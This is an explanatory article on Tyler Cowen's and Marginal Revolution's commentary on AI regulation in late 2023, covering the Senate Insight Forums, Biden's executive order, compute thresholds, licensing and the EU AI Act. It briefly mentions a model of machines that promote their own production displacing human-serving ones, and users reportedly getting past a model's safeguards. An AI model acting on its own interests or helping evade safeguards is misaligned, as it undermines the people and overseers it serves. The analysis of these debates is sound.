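# Marginal Revolution on AI regulation in late 2023: the Biden executive order, the Bletchley summit and the EU AI Act

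## The blog, its two authors and the policy events of autumn 2023

Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University in Virginia, have written the economics blog Marginal Revolution daily since August 2003. They would have considered a few thousand academic readers a success, but within a decade it was one of the most widely read economics blogs in the world, according to Cowen's interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler. By 2023 the blog covered artificial intelligence (AI) as readily as monetary policy or Iranian film.

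In autumn 2023 several governments acted on AI at almost the same time. American senators held closed meetings with company heads and academics, President Biden signed an executive order, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the European Union reached a deal on its AI Act, a general law on the technology. Cowen commented on these events as they happened, once at column length and otherwise in a line or two. The posts from those weeks that are recognisably Tabarrok's deal with other subjects, so "the Marginal Revolution view" of AI regulation in late 2023 is mostly Cowen's.

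### The two authors

Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason and is chairman and faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at the university. In 2023 he also wrote a column for Bloomberg; he has since moved to The Free Press. He was an enthusiastic user of AI. In autumn 2023 he published *GOAT*, a book on who was the greatest economist of all time, together with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered readers' questions about the book.

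Tabarrok, also a professor of economics at George Mason, holds a chair at Mercatus and has published on law and economics, criminology and regulatory policy. He advised the American government during the pandemic on using incentives to speed up vaccine production, according to *Alex Tabarrok*, a short biography from the Mercatus Center. He and Cowen wrote the textbook *Modern Principles of Economics* and founded Marginal Revolution University, an online teaching platform.

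### What a post, a link or a reprinted email is worth as evidence

Cowen expressed his views on AI policy in four forms. The Bloomberg columns deserve the most weight because they are signed and fully argued, and the blog usually announced them with an excerpt.

Full posts on the blog come next, though many consist largely of quotation. A post from about 28 October 2023, for example, reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, who modelled how machines that promote their own production might displace machines that serve human ends. The blogger's own opinion is nearly the opposite of the abstract. The blogger welcomes the paper for finally putting some of these claims into a model, "whether or not you agree", and then proposes three changes to its assumptions.

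The third form, "assorted links", is a numbered list, usually of six to eight items, that Cowen posts almost daily. Some items are bare links, which show only that he thought something worth a look. Others include a verdict of a few words, which is weak evidence of his views because he seldom gives a reason. His praise doesn't necessarily mean he agrees. On 30 November 2023, he linked to an essay arguing that AI is easy to control and described it as "Speculative, but a good example of how the discourse runs". His verdicts can also be ironic. On 10 November, he told readers not to waste their time on a piece, "Because, of all pieces, it comes closest to what I hear from insiders."

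Reprinted emails, which are tagged "from my email" in their titles, are the weakest evidence of the blog's own position. Sometimes a reply follows, as when a reader asked in mid-November which places in the world most underperform and got seven numbered nominations, but often there is none. The blog also prints emails that contradict its posts. In mid-November, it passed on a columnist's claim that sub-Saharan Africa had lost another decade of growth, and soon afterwards it ran an email from Ken Opalo, who objected that the story was not so simple. The one email about the executive order, Lebron (2023), in *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, appeared without comment. It is evidence of what Lebron thought and that Cowen found it interesting.

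### The calendar

The table sets the blog's posts beside the events.

| Date (2023) | Event | On Marginal Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Second AI Insight Forum in the US Senate, with Cowen present | |
| 29 October | | Links post with an item on the coming executive order |
| 30 October | President Biden signs the executive order | |
| 31 October | | Links post with an item on the order and a link to Cowen's Bloomberg column on regulating AI; Lebron's email |
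| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | |
| November | Dispute among EU governments over the AI Act | |
| 11 November | | Links post with an item on the EU's AI rules |
| 13 November | | Links post with an item on a possible agreement on AI between Biden and Xi Jinping |
| 16 or 17 November | | Short post on Britain's plans for AI law |
| 8 December | Provisional deal on the EU AI Act | |

The AI Insight Forums were nine private meetings that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, hosted with three colleagues between September and December. Schumer thought the usual committee hearings were inadequate for the subject. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists all 21 guests at the second forum, which covered innovation and lasted three hours. Three were investors, namely Marc Andreessen, John Doerr and Steve Case. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Aidan Gomez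 of the language-model developer Cohere, Sean McClain of AbSci, Evan Smith of Altana Technologies and Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron came from industry. The guests also included Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, which builds open models, and Austin Carson and Ylli Bajraktari, who lead the policy organisations SeedAI and SCSP respectively. Amanda Ballantyne represented the trade union federation AFL-CIO, and the NAACP and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent their presidents, Derrick Johnson and Alexandra Reeve Givens.

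The remaining seven guests came from universities and research institutes. Cowen was the only economist among them. Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had worked on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Max Tegmark had helped write the March open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. The other three were Jodi Forlizzi, Kofi Nyarko and Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT.

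The guests, who included Tegmark and Andreessen, disagreed most about how much regulation was reasonable. Andreessen had published a manifesto the week before in which he called deaths that faster AI progress could have prevented "a form of murder". Reeve Givens told Miller that the tension was very visible but did not seem insurmountable. Schumer had opened by recalling that every guest at the first forum had raised a hand when asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI.

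Cowen's remarks there are harder to establish. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists written statements by most of the guests but none by Cowen. The source for his considered position in these weeks is the Bloomberg column he linked to on 31 October.

The executive order came six days after the forum. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. That mattered in 2023 because an AI law had no chance of passing a polarised Congress, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's survey of the week. Carnegie Mellon University's *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Opens Door to Possible Regulations* noted that major technology companies supported the order and that many questions about its long-term effects were unanswered. The summit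 opened two days after the order at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It ended with a declaration signed by 28 governments, including China's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and by the autumn of 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the member governments were trying to settle a final text. They disagreed mainly about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. According to a forum post from that December, *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, France and Germany led the governments that wanted to leave these models out of the act, and Spain led those that wanted to keep them in. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* dates the provisional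 agreement to 8 December. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* reports that the negotiators spent nearly 40 hours in their Brussels meeting room, until the early morning of the 9th.

### Who wrote which post

The blog has two writers, but there is good evidence that Cowen wrote the posts on the executive order. Marginal Revolution's *Tuesday assorted links* (2023), posted on 31 October, includes the item "My Bloomberg column on how to regulate AI", and Cowen was the Bloomberg columnist. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) collected responses from dozens of people and filed both the 31 October post's remarks on the order and the Lebron email under the heading "Tyler Cowen Watch". Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, opposes Cowen on this subject and had followed those posts closely.

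Marginal Revolution's *Sunday assorted links* (2023), posted on 29 October, and the links posts of 11 and 13 November are attributed to Cowen because the series is his. The short post on Britain is probably his too, since it puts a dry title over a quoted news report, as he often does, but nothing in it confirms that he wrote it.

Tabarrok was writing about other subjects. On 29 or 30 October he attacked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, over a lawsuit that had bankrupted LBRY, a video-sharing project built on a blockchain. The post can be attributed to him because it includes the sentence "I was a long-time LBRY advisor", and LBRY's biography page, *Alex Tabarrok*, lists him as its economic advisor. Two mid-November posts on Marginal Revolution also appear to be his. One argues that new federal controls on drug prices will lead to fewer new drugs,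 and the other reports that looser building limits in Mumbai led to more and cheaper flats. At the end of the month he reviewed *The Big Fail*, a book on pandemic policy, and cited his own papers.

All four posts criticise a regulator or a rule, but none mentions AI policy, so they are not a reliable guide to what Tabarrok thought of the executive order. His objections also do not extend to government action as such, since the same review calls Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid for the rapid development of Covid vaccines, "the shining jewel of the pandemic".

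In the quarrel over the order, Mowshowitz quotes Maxwell Tabarrok's sarcastic remark that laws that only require reports from officials never grow into anything burdensome. Maxwell Tabarrok is a different writer from Alex Tabarrok, and his remark is not evidence of Alex's opinion. FEE's contributor profile, *Maxwell Tabarrok*, describes a University of Virginia graduate who blogs at *Maximum Progress*, and Harvard University's *Maxwell Tabarrok* lists him as a doctoral candidate in economics.

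### Precaution, licences, uses and thresholds

Much of the argument that autumn turned on a few ideas about how to regulate a technology whose harms lie mostly in the future.

Precautionary regulation imposes duties before a harm has appeared, and it often requires the developer or the user to prove that a product is safe. Bonnie Castillo, the head of the union National Nurses United and a guest at the third forum on 1 November, wanted such rules for hospitals. Miller reports that she asked Congress to require employers to show that the AI tools they bring into the workplace are safe and equitable.

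Licensing is a strict form of precaution under which nobody may build or release a system without official permission. A company already needs such permission to sell a medicine, which an agency grants only after examining the evidence. The executive order contained no such rule for AI, and the Columbia Journalism Review gave this as one reason supporters of the technology might be content with the order.

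Regulation by use applies rules to what people do with AI. A program that sorts job applications would come under hiring rules whatever model it used, but using the same model to write poems would not come under any rules. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called this regulating "at the application layer". Cowen's related proposal, modular regulation, would leave each use to the body that already oversees its field.

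A compute threshold applies a rule to a model based on how much calculation went into training it. The order set its main threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers), above which the developer had to report to the government. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of training text). By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26.

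Accounts differ on whether any company had crossed the threshold by October 2023. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that existing systems from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all met it. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no company had yet trained a model that large and that the rule might not apply to any company until after 2025. Hammond's account is more credible because it fits the complaints of the rule's opponents, who warned that small companies would cross the threshold in future as computers improved.

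The order required a report above its threshold, but a stricter law could require a licence or forbid training above the threshold altogether. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Willison (2023) quoted on 13 November, compared such caps on training to limits on the size of databases and predicted that they would not age well. Ng objected even to the reporting rule. He argued that small everyday devices will eventually match today's supercomputers and that reporting duties tend to grow.

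Hammond answered that nobody can predict the abilities of a highly general system well enough to list its uses in advance, so some rule has to apply to the model itself. Mowshowitz added that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a ban on particular uses is very hard to enforce. A serious attempt would mean monitoring what people ask their computers to do, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a few enormous training runs. Both replies depend on how dangerous a general model can be before anyone has chosen a use for it. If it is not very dangerous at that stage, rules for hiring, lending and medicine cover most of what matters, and a government can wait for harms to appear.

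## Cowen's case for waiting before passing a general AI law

Cowen argued in *New laws to regulate AI would be premature* that the United States should put off any general AI law. This is the Bloomberg column he linked to on 31 October, under the title it carried in the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper. He introduces it as an outline of what he had told Schumer's forum the week before, so it is also the best record of his remarks there. The shorter version in the newspaper Gulf Today omits his case against licensing and ends just before he allows that general rules might be right later.

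Cowen argues that nobody yet knows what AI is best used for. Companies and their customers will find out by trying things, and officials who know little about AI cannot do it for them. Laws against fraud and violence already apply to AI services, and the bodies that oversee medicine or law can deal with AI advice in those fields. He thinks a licence would not work, because the technology is so general that its uses are hard to predict, and because some of the harm will be the user's fault. He therefore wants Congress not to regulate AI as such until the industry has settled down and people understand the risks better. After that, he writes, the country "might consider more general regulations for AI".

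### What he wanted done at once

Cowen gave about half of the column to measures that he thought would speed up AI and the sciences that use it. He wanted the government to admit many more skilled foreigners, especially those who work on AI, and cited the British-Canadian Geoffrey Hinton and the Albanian Mira Murati as examples of what the country gains. He wanted medical research funding to work less like the bureaucratic National Institutes of Health and more like the National Science Foundation or, better still, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which lets its managers take risks with grants. He complained that new chip factories need several layers of permits and environmental review, even though the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises them, treats them as a priority.

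He also wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve drugs faster. Critics already called the agency too slow, and he thought the problem could become much worse if AI doubled or tripled the number of candidate drugs. For example, an agency that can decide 50 applications a year but receives 150 adds 100 to its backlog every year.

Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, presented the FDA to the same senators as a model. He argued that the agency keeps medicines safe and has also helped build the world's leading drug industry. Much of the disagreement over licensing AI is about whether Cowen or Tegmark is right about drug regulation.

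Cowen's proposals are all compatible with regulating AI. A government could admit more researchers, speed up its permits and also license large models, so the case for waiting depends on other arguments.

### Experiment, existing law and licences

Cowen thought this market experiment was most valuable in 2023, because people learn the most from a trial when they know the least. A detailed rule written that year would have been based on guesses about what AI was for. He added that few officials had any expertise in AI.

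Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge, but they propose that governments, instead of waiting, require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which could hire the experts that ministries can't. This would address the shortage of expertise but not Cowen's other difficulty, since a private regulator in 2023 would have known no better than a public one how people would end up using AI.

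A more damaging objection is that a company trying out a product learns what its customers want, but may learn about harm to everyone else much later or not at all. Tegmark's example was social media, where companies built recommendation algorithms that held attention very well and, he said, turned out to favour extreme and false material. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying that Congress had failed on social media and must act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Cowen had doubts about the precedent. His links post of 30 October on Marginal Revolution included "yet another paper" that found only weak evidence that YouTube radicalises its viewers. If social media did less harm than Blumenthal believed, waiting to regulate it did less harm too.

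Although Cowen relied on existing law, he wanted federal, state and local bodies to start reviewing their rules at once, and he expected them to end up with more regulation in some fields and less in others. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offers an argument for this modular approach that Cowen leaves out. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues against a single AI agency on the grounds that dozens of agencies already know how to regulate hiring, lending or medicine. An agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and take over much of the work of Congress.

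Tegmark partly agreed. He told the senators that existing rules, perhaps with minor changes, might be enough for "narrow" AI built for one task in one sector. But he did not think those rules could cover advanced general-purpose systems, which span the agencies' jurisdictions and have abilities that no agency has dealt with before. He wanted a central authority for those systems.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, challenge the premise on different grounds. Programmers build up "technical debt" when they patch old code instead of rewriting it, which makes each new feature harder to add than the last. Ramzanali and Lenhart think American technology policy has built up the same kind of debt by stretching laws written for other industries. AI also depends on markets in data, cloud computing and search whose problems, they say, Congress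 never dealt with. They want a new expert agency. Their complaint does not refute Cowen, who had said that the old rules needed significant changes, but it does show that his plan for modular regulation depends on agencies and legislatures making those changes.

Cowen opposed licensing that would require a company to prove that its AI will cause no harm or is very unlikely to. He thought such a requirement would have been just as unwise for the printing press or early automation. A printer could not have listed in advance every book that might be printed, and the author of a libel bears at least part of the blame for it. He also thought that licensing schemes tend to get caught up in bureaucratic and political squabbles. The history of printing gives him some support, since England licensed the press for much of the seventeenth century and used the licences to censor.

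Tegmark asked for nearly what Cowen rejected. Developers would have to pass independent audits and get a licence before deployment, and they would carry the burden of proof. But his proposal was narrower than the one Cowen described, covering highly capable general-purpose systems and AI in risky settings such as critical infrastructure. For these, auditors would ask whether the expected benefits outweighed the risks. He demanded something close to certainty only for "uncontrollable" AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability at almost every mental task. Cowen's objection that nobody can prove a general technology harmless is strong against that demand but much weaker against an audit that weighs benefits and risks.

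The point that users are at fault is also weaker than it looks. Governments license explosives dealers even though every bombing is the bomber's fault, because punishing the bomber afterwards doesn't undo the damage. The two sides disagree about whether AI resembles explosives or printing presses, and the column compares it only with the press.

### A medical chatbot under three rules

Cowen applied his approach to a hypothetical AI that gives better diagnoses than human doctors but still makes mistakes. He asked whether the company should be subject to malpractice law and said he would prefer "user beware", the rule that applies to people who look up their symptoms on Google.

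In a hypothetical example, doctors seriously harm 10 out of every 10,000 patients through a wrong diagnosis, and the AI harms 5.

Malpractice law makes professionals pay for negligent mistakes, so the company's liability depends largely on how courts define negligence for an AI. The company will seldom lose if a court compares the AI with a competent doctor. But if the court asks whether a better program would have given the patient the right advice, the company may have to pay for all five mistakes per 10,000 patients. At $200,000 each, that is $1 million, or $100 per consultation, which no free service could survive. Some patients would go back to doctors, who make twice as many mistakes, and people without a doctor would get no advice. However, the company would also have a strong reason to reduce its mistakes from five to four.

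Under "user beware" the company pays nothing and the five patients bear their own losses. The service stays cheap, and if all 10,000 patients switch to it, the number harmed falls by half. But the maker of a rival AI that harms 20 would pay nothing either, and patients can't easily tell the two apart. The comparison with Google is also loose, because a search engine links to pages other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own answer for the patient. Tegmark wanted the opposite rule for advanced general-purpose systems. He asked Congress to make their developers liable for harm and to clarify that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI-generated text.

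The effect of licensing depends on the standard the agency sets. An agency that requires no harm at all would never approve the better AI, while one that requires only fewer mistakes than doctors make would approve it after a delay. If a million patients a year would have used it, each year of delay means 500 avoidable injuries. But the same review would also keep out the AI that harms 20 in 10,000, which would injure 1,000 more people a year than doctors do.

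So the best rule depends on how well people can tell good products from bad ones before release. Cowen's example assumes an AI already known to be better than doctors, but someone would first have to establish that. He admitted that the question needed deeper thought. He objected to licensing AI services "as entities unto themselves", but a licence for medical AI alone would fit his modular scheme, since health regulators already approve drugs and devices.

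### Harm that nobody can reverse

Waiting is sensible when people can correct their mistakes. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the victims can sue, the company can fix the product and the legislature can write a better rule the next year. Cowen's critics denied that the most capable systems would allow such corrections. Tegmark pointed to the publication of model weights, the numbers set during training that anyone needs to run a model. Once a developer puts them online, nobody can recall the copies, so Tegmark wanted an assessment before publication.

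Mowshowitz went further in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. He wrote that with a sufficiently capable and widely available AI, "the technology implies its application", because somebody will do whatever the model makes possible. He thought a powerful enough system could be deadly even if no user chose to misuse it. He argued that capable models should be considered dangerous until someone shows they are safe, and he could think of no sane alternative. Cowen does not appear to have replied to that post.

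This objection is the most serious because it can succeed even if Cowen is right that the uses of AI are unknown, officials are ignorant and licences are clumsy. Waiting could still be a mistake if something terrible and permanent happens in the meantime. Cowen does not discuss that possibility in the column. The dangers he names there are fraud, violence and bad professional advice.

Earlier in 2023, Cowen had written a post on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity. In the comments on Mowshowitz's reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk, AI*, one reader was baffled that Cowen seemed to treat uncertainty as a reason to worry less. Another took him to mean that when the future is very uncertain, any particular disaster is unlikely. The commenters settled on calling this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Cowen's October column has a milder version of the same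 problem. If nobody can predict how a technology will be used, nobody can predict that its uses will be harmless, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait before passing a law.

The choice depends on a comparison of costs. Let B be the benefit of another year of free experiment and C the cost of a bad rule that may last for decades. Let p be the chance that an irreversible disaster begins in that year, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of the danger that an early rule would remove. Waiting is better if

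B + C > p × r × L.

Mowshowitz believes that p is substantial and that L includes everyone alive. A reader can accept both and still agree with Cowen if r is close to zero, because a rule aimed at the wrong thing incurs C and prevents nothing. Cowen's remarks about officials who know little of AI are stronger as an argument about r than as a general complaint about bureaucrats. But they don't show that r is zero for something as simple as an inspection before a developer publishes a model's weights.

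Mowshowitz conceded that rules can be hard to reverse too. He called slippery-slope arguments about regulation "usually valid" and said he would gladly join the people who make them on almost any other subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, worried in an interview that the world might overreact and never build advanced AI, which he thought unlikely but tragic. Mowshowitz noted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that Bostrom talked about existential risk for most of the interview and raised this worry only in the last fifth. He wrote that people who dismiss AI risk had reacted "About how you would expect" and gave a Marginal Revolution links post as an example.

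Tegmark argued against waiting by pointing to nuclear power. He told the senators that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He said lax oversight had caused the accident, which then led to harsh rules. If he is right, even people who fear heavy regulation have reason to worry about waiting, because a government that waits may write a worse law in a panic. Cowen could reply that the harsh rules did the lasting damage, but that would make it more important to avoid the accident that led to them.

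Some critics looked for a policy between licensing and waiting. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, a 2023 post on the blog For Our Posterity, proposes a crash programme of AI safety research, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, while the companies regulate themselves under independent monitoring. The post describes Cowen's own position as surprisingly close to "Just go for it".

### What he said about China

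Cowen's October column gives only weak support to the idea that he opposes AI rules because he fears they would hold back American companies while China raced ahead. He mentions China twice. He first says the United States may never match China in raw computing power, but this is part of his argument for immigration, since talented people would rather live in America. Later he lists whether American companies have kept their lead over Chinese ones among the things that time will make clear. He never says that a licence would give China that lead.

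He had said something much closer to it in the spring, in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (Cowen, 2023), which opposed the six-month pause that Tegmark's institute had called for. He predicted that a slowdown would damage national security and could drive talent away from American companies. He also expected politicians to extend the pause, since nobody had said what proof would allow work to start again. By 2026 he was making the geopolitical case in cultural terms as well. In *AI With a Western Soul* (Sullivan and Finer, 2026), a podcast episode hosted by two former national security officials, he said that the smartest AIs were very Western and called this arguably the greatest soft-power victory in history.

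The claim about Cowen's motives is therefore fair for his writing as a whole, but most of the evidence for it is outside the column. Tegmark replied that winning a race to build systems nobody can control would leave the winner less secure. The argument from China also fits badly with a promise to regulate later, because a close rival would be just as good a reason for delay then.

### Tabarrok on the cost of regulators

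Tabarrok seems to have written no post on AI regulation that autumn, but his posts about other regulators show how he reasons about the burdens of regulation. In a post on the company LBRY, he quoted at length from a dissent by Hester Peirce, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC had not accused LBRY of fraud, and the company's product worked, but the agency first asked for $44 million and later cut the demand to $111,614. Peirce said a company like LBRY had no real way to register its tokens as the law required.

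The case suggests that regulating through existing law can be harsh. The SEC applied old securities law to blockchains case by case, without passing a new rule, and Peirce wished that it had spent the effort on a framework that companies could follow. An AI company might have the same experience under modular regulation if the agencies enforced their old rules without first revising them.

In his November post on drug prices, Tabarrok argued that price controls bring a benefit voters see immediately, while the main harm is that companies never develop some new drugs. He cited an estimate of about 135 fewer drugs by 2039. Requiring a licence for AI could do similar hidden harm by keeping some products from ever appearing. But short-sighted voters may also neglect a disaster that is years away, so his reasoning can support precaution as easily as delay, though he drew neither conclusion about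 AI.

### Cowen's position in 2025 and 2026

Cowen has continued to oppose general rules, though his reasons have changed. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page lists columns from late 2025 in which he attacked Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and President Trump's attempts to control large companies, but none from those months about a general AI law. In March 2026 he published "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its summary, the government may be tempted to slow AI down, but "unfortunately, our enemies won't."

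A post from the same month on Marginal Revolution (2026), probably also his, defends an informal arrangement in which AI companies keep their products fairly safe without a law. They do so because they know that if national security officials saw something alarming in a new product, the officials would tell the president and Congress, and stricter regulation would probably follow. The writer thought this had worked relatively well and that Congress "simply isn't up to the job".

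Three months later the government used formal powers, imposing an export control that barred Anthropic from offering its Fable 5 model to anyone who was not an American citizen. The company could comply only by withdrawing the model altogether. Officials believed that users had found a way around some of its safeguards, which Anthropic denied. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, criticised the control, calling the danger debatable and warning that such a move could cripple AI progress. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the government lifted the control around the beginning of July. The episode exposed a weakness in the informal arrangement, which relies on officials who can threaten to act, while no general law on AI specifies when they will do so or what a company must then prove.

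On 22 October 2026, about three years after the forum, Cowen wrote that AI could stay lightly regulated for now. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports that he gave no data and based this view on his belief that much of the American economy ends up overregulated once rules arrive. If AI had too few rules for now, he wrote, overregulation would have "decades, maybe centuries" to make up for it. In 2023 he had wanted to wait because people knew too little, a reason that weakens as they learn more about the uses and risks of AI. His 2026 reason, that any rules will eventually become excessive, does not weaken as people learn more, and it implies no point at which Congress should pass a general law.

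## What Cowen and his correspondents said about the executive order

President Biden signed the order six days after Schumer's forum. It left out licensing, the kind of regulation Cowen had argued against most directly, but placed requirements on the companies that train the largest models.

### What the order required

The order's main duty is in section 4.2 (Federal Register 2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make a biological weapon. The company had to describe its training plans, name whoever held the model's weights and explain how it protected them from theft. It also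 had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The threshold of 10^26 operations would apply until Commerce wrote its own technical definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

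The main threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips running for a number of days. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a long training run. For 50,000 of them, the time needed is

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

The same chips could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in under five hours. The biological threshold is far lower, and 1,000 chips would pass it in about three days.

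Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, quotes George Mathew's much shorter estimate of 12 days. Mathew assumed a cluster running at its theoretical maximum speed, which no real training run achieves. He used a speed of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which the order required owners to report a cluster. The policy researcher Lennart Heim calculated that such a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s and said there was no public information about one that large.

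Most of the order's nearly 20,000 words were instructions to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to the government. Mowshowitz, who read the whole text, concluded that it mostly required reports, nearly all from officials. He thought only two of the other measures mattered much. One would tighten checks on who can buy synthetic DNA, and the other would make it easier for skilled foreigners to get visas, which Cowen had asked for in his column.

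### Cowen's two verdicts

Cowen first mentioned the order in a links post on Marginal Revolution on 29 October, the day before Biden signed it. The press already had a draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) describes a 111-page version dated 23 October. Cowen linked to an item on the order and added "file under: 'Lina Khan, accelerationist'". Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and was known for her cases against large technology companies. An accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible, so the label looks absurd for her.

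Cowen did not explain the joke, but he probably meant that the order would speed AI up by accident. The order encourages the FTC to use its powers to keep the AI market competitive, and more competition usually means faster progress. Competition law also makes it risky for the leading companies to agree to slow down, which Mowshowitz found "rather horrifying". On this reading, Khan would speed AI up by enforcing competition law. This assumes that the draft already had the clause on competition. Cowen may instead have been sarcastic about a regulator who would slow AI down, but the first reading is more likely because two days later he printed an email arguing that the order would speed AI up.

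On 31 October, Cowen linked to several comments on the order, including one by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and "yet another negative take". He wrote on Marginal Revolution that he agreed with "the general perspective of the more negative takes", but that perhaps the critics were "overrating the legality/enforcement of the actual Order".

Cowen gave no reasons for the doubt, but others did. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Andrew Ng objected that presidents normally reserve it for wars and emergencies. The commentator Brian Chau asked lawyers whether an executive order could make anyone comply. Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, offered at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit if an agency tried to carry out the order.

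Mowshowitz replied to Cowen that there was nothing to enforce, at least not yet. That overstates the point, since Commerce had instructions to require reports from private companies, and a company could have refused to provide them. Cowen's doubt does not count against Thierer, who had also written that it was unclear how far the agencies could stretch their legal authority.

### Lebron's case that the order would speed AI up

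Cowen printed Agustin Lebron's email after the links post, as the last item in the October archive of Marginal Revolution. Lebron gave three reasons for thinking that the order would accelerate AI. Mowshowitz replied that he was confused about why any of it would change what anyone does.

Lebron first argued that the order would encourage OpenAI's competitors. He accepted that the threshold was only a requirement to register, "for now", but thought a company that could build a system up to that size would compete on more equal terms. Reporting costs far too little to have this effect. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the figures above, or about $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A compliance office costing $2 million a year would add less than 2 per cent. The argument works only if developers expect the reporting threshold to become a limit, because the leaders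 would then have to stop there while their rivals caught up.

His second argument was that the order would revive research into sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of data. He thought researchers had neglected it for years because adding computation was easier. A model that needs half as much text also needs about half as many operations, so greater efficiency could keep a model below the threshold. But saving half of a $139 million bill is already a far stronger reason to do this research than avoiding some paperwork. If Lebron was right, the threshold would become less useful as a safety measure. Mowshowitz expected efficiency to improve quickly with or without the order, so that 10^26 operations would produce ever more capable models, and he thought the government might eventually have to lower the threshold.

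Lebron's last argument was that official concern would legitimise work on more capable AI. An executive order would show that the government thought the technology important, and more attention and money would follow. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would learn from the order that AI mattered, since the government was plainly behind everyone else. He also asked what would not count as acceleration by this logic. This is his best reply, because a law restricting AI would show official concern even more clearly than a request for reports.

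A commenter called Marcel, who said he worked for a federal agency, made a narrower argument that Mowshowitz accepted. Marcel said every agency had some staff who wanted to use AI and others who thought it too risky, and the first group could now cite the president's support. That would increase the use of AI in government offices but do little for the capabilities of the models.

### The regulatory ratchet

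Thierer worried less about the order's immediate demands than about what agencies would later build on them. In the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he warned of "death by a thousand cuts". He expected agencies to turn the voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into a "back-door regulatory regime", and thought Congress's inaction would make this easier. The government could also put conditions on AI into its contracts, which would bind any company that wanted to sell to it. Thierer feared that Khan's FTC would become the country's AI regulator in practice, so he thought the clause that may have prompted Cowen's joke about acceleration would slow AI down.

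Nabeel Qureshi wrote more generally that regulations usually start out reasonable, but the worry is that "they're a one-way ratchet". His example was institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine Reason wrote that the rules would not bind foreign competitors, who could overtake American developers "hampered by bureaucratic fetters".

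Mowshowitz replied that the critics were describing a different document. James Broughel complained in Forbes that the government was firing before it aimed, and Mowshowitz answered that it had aimed and not fired. If the reporting duty stayed as it was, the developer of an obviously safe system could satisfy it in a few lines giving the amount of computation, the data centre and the standard tests it had run. Mowshowitz also complained that people who object to every proposal with the same generic reasoning tell nobody anything about the particular proposal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers who favour open models and had reason to fear strict rules, thought the order was good news on balance and noted that it included no licensing.

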